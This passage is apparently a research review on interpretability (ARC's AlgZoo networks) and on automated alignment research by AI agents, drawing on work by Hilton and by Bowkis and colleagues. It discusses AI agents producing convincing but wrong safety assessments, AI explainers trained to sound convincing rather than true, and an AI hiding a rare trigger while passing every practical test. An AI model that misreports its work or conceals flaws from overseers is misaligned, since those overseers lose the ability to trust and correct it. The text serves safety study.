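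Partial understanding can be useful now, which favors the pragmatic view. A probe that catches most harmful requests is worth having even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. But the argument for full understanding is strongest for one-in-a-billion failures, because experiments give little feedback about them.

The ambitious view calls for full understanding, which has proved extremely hard to achieve. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Many language models have billions of parameters, but the largest *AlgZoo* network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and failed to understand it fully.

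ARC's researchers fully understood one of the smallest networks, which has ten parameters and is meant to pick the smaller of two numbers. They showed from the weights that its output consists of a few straight-line pieces, nearly all of which give the right answer. This understanding let them calculate, with a handful of arithmetic operations, that the network should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

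The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far, and others find the largest when one particular number is left out. The researchers understood this method well enough to build a somewhat larger network by hand that uses it and is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't use what they had learned to calculate the original network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling could estimate it. So by ARC's standard they hadn't explained the network, though most people would say they had learned a lot about it.

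ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described models of this size as remarkably hard to interpret in full. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to understand a large model completely before using it. ARC's alternative also warrants caution, because no algorithm has produced a full understanding of the 432-parameter network either.

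### Research errors that people can't see

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens when AI agents do most of the research on whether the next model is safe. They argue that even if the agents aren't secretly working against their developers, the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

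The argument relies on a distinction between *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, and *fuzzy* tasks, where they may disagree. One fuzzy task is judging how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one, and people often get such judgments wrong. In physics, experiments eventually correct mistakes of this kind, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous model.

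Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

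Combining many studies creates another problem, even if each one is sound. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each would miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a dangerous model is one in ten billion. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 2 per cent chance of being false, and they all fail if it is. The chance that all ten would miss a dangerous model is then about one in fifty, even if each study's error rate is still one in ten. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

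Objective benchmarks arguably avoid much of this problem. If a training method is supposed to stop a model from obeying hidden instructions, people can run a new test to check whether it does, however strange the agent's reasoning was. The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks supports this argument, as do Chen and colleagues' results on benchmarks their agents had never seen. When people can measure a failure well, they don't have to understand the method before using it.

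The reply is weaker when it is unclear what a benchmark measures. The agents' best method for deception did much better on its benchmarks than in open-ended conversations, and deciding which result is better evidence about honesty is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents will eventually design the benchmarks themselves, and a flaw in one would then affect all the research that uses it. However, they give more arguments than measurements, and they acknowledge that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch.

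### Asking another AI to explain

A possible compromise is to have another AI study the tool and explain it to people. ARC did something similar with the counterexample to its conjecture. GPT-6 Astra wrote a short summary of the internal OpenAI model's output, and Hilton and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra can readily reproduce a counterexample from it. This is good evidence that the summary contains enough information for that model, but much weaker evidence that a person could learn the idea from it, because the summary is a dense paragraph about nested groups, cached paths and padding.

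Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for bodies of research. Agents would condense many studies into a few especially informative ones, and would score well if a separate agent could predict the other studies' conclusions from those few. People would then have much less to check.

However, someone who can't judge a tool may not be able to judge an explanation of it. If the AI that explains the tool was trained on human approval, it may have learned to give convincing explanations, whether or not they are true. It may also miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote the tool, particularly if both are versions of one model. The explanation would then make people more confident in the tool without giving them better reason to trust it.

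People can partly avoid this problem by asking AIs for predictions that can be tested. One AI might say that the estimator has to multiply its answer by 1.75 because it misses a fixed share of failures, and another that its standard deviation is 5 per cent too small. For failures with a probability of one in a hundred, the correction should still be 1.75 if the first AI is right, but 1.40 if the second is. Testing a hundred thousand random inputs would show which is right, and the person running the test wouldn't need to know how either AI had reached its answer. But an AI that had overlooked the one-in-100-million trigger, or was hiding it, could still pass every test that the laboratory could practically run.
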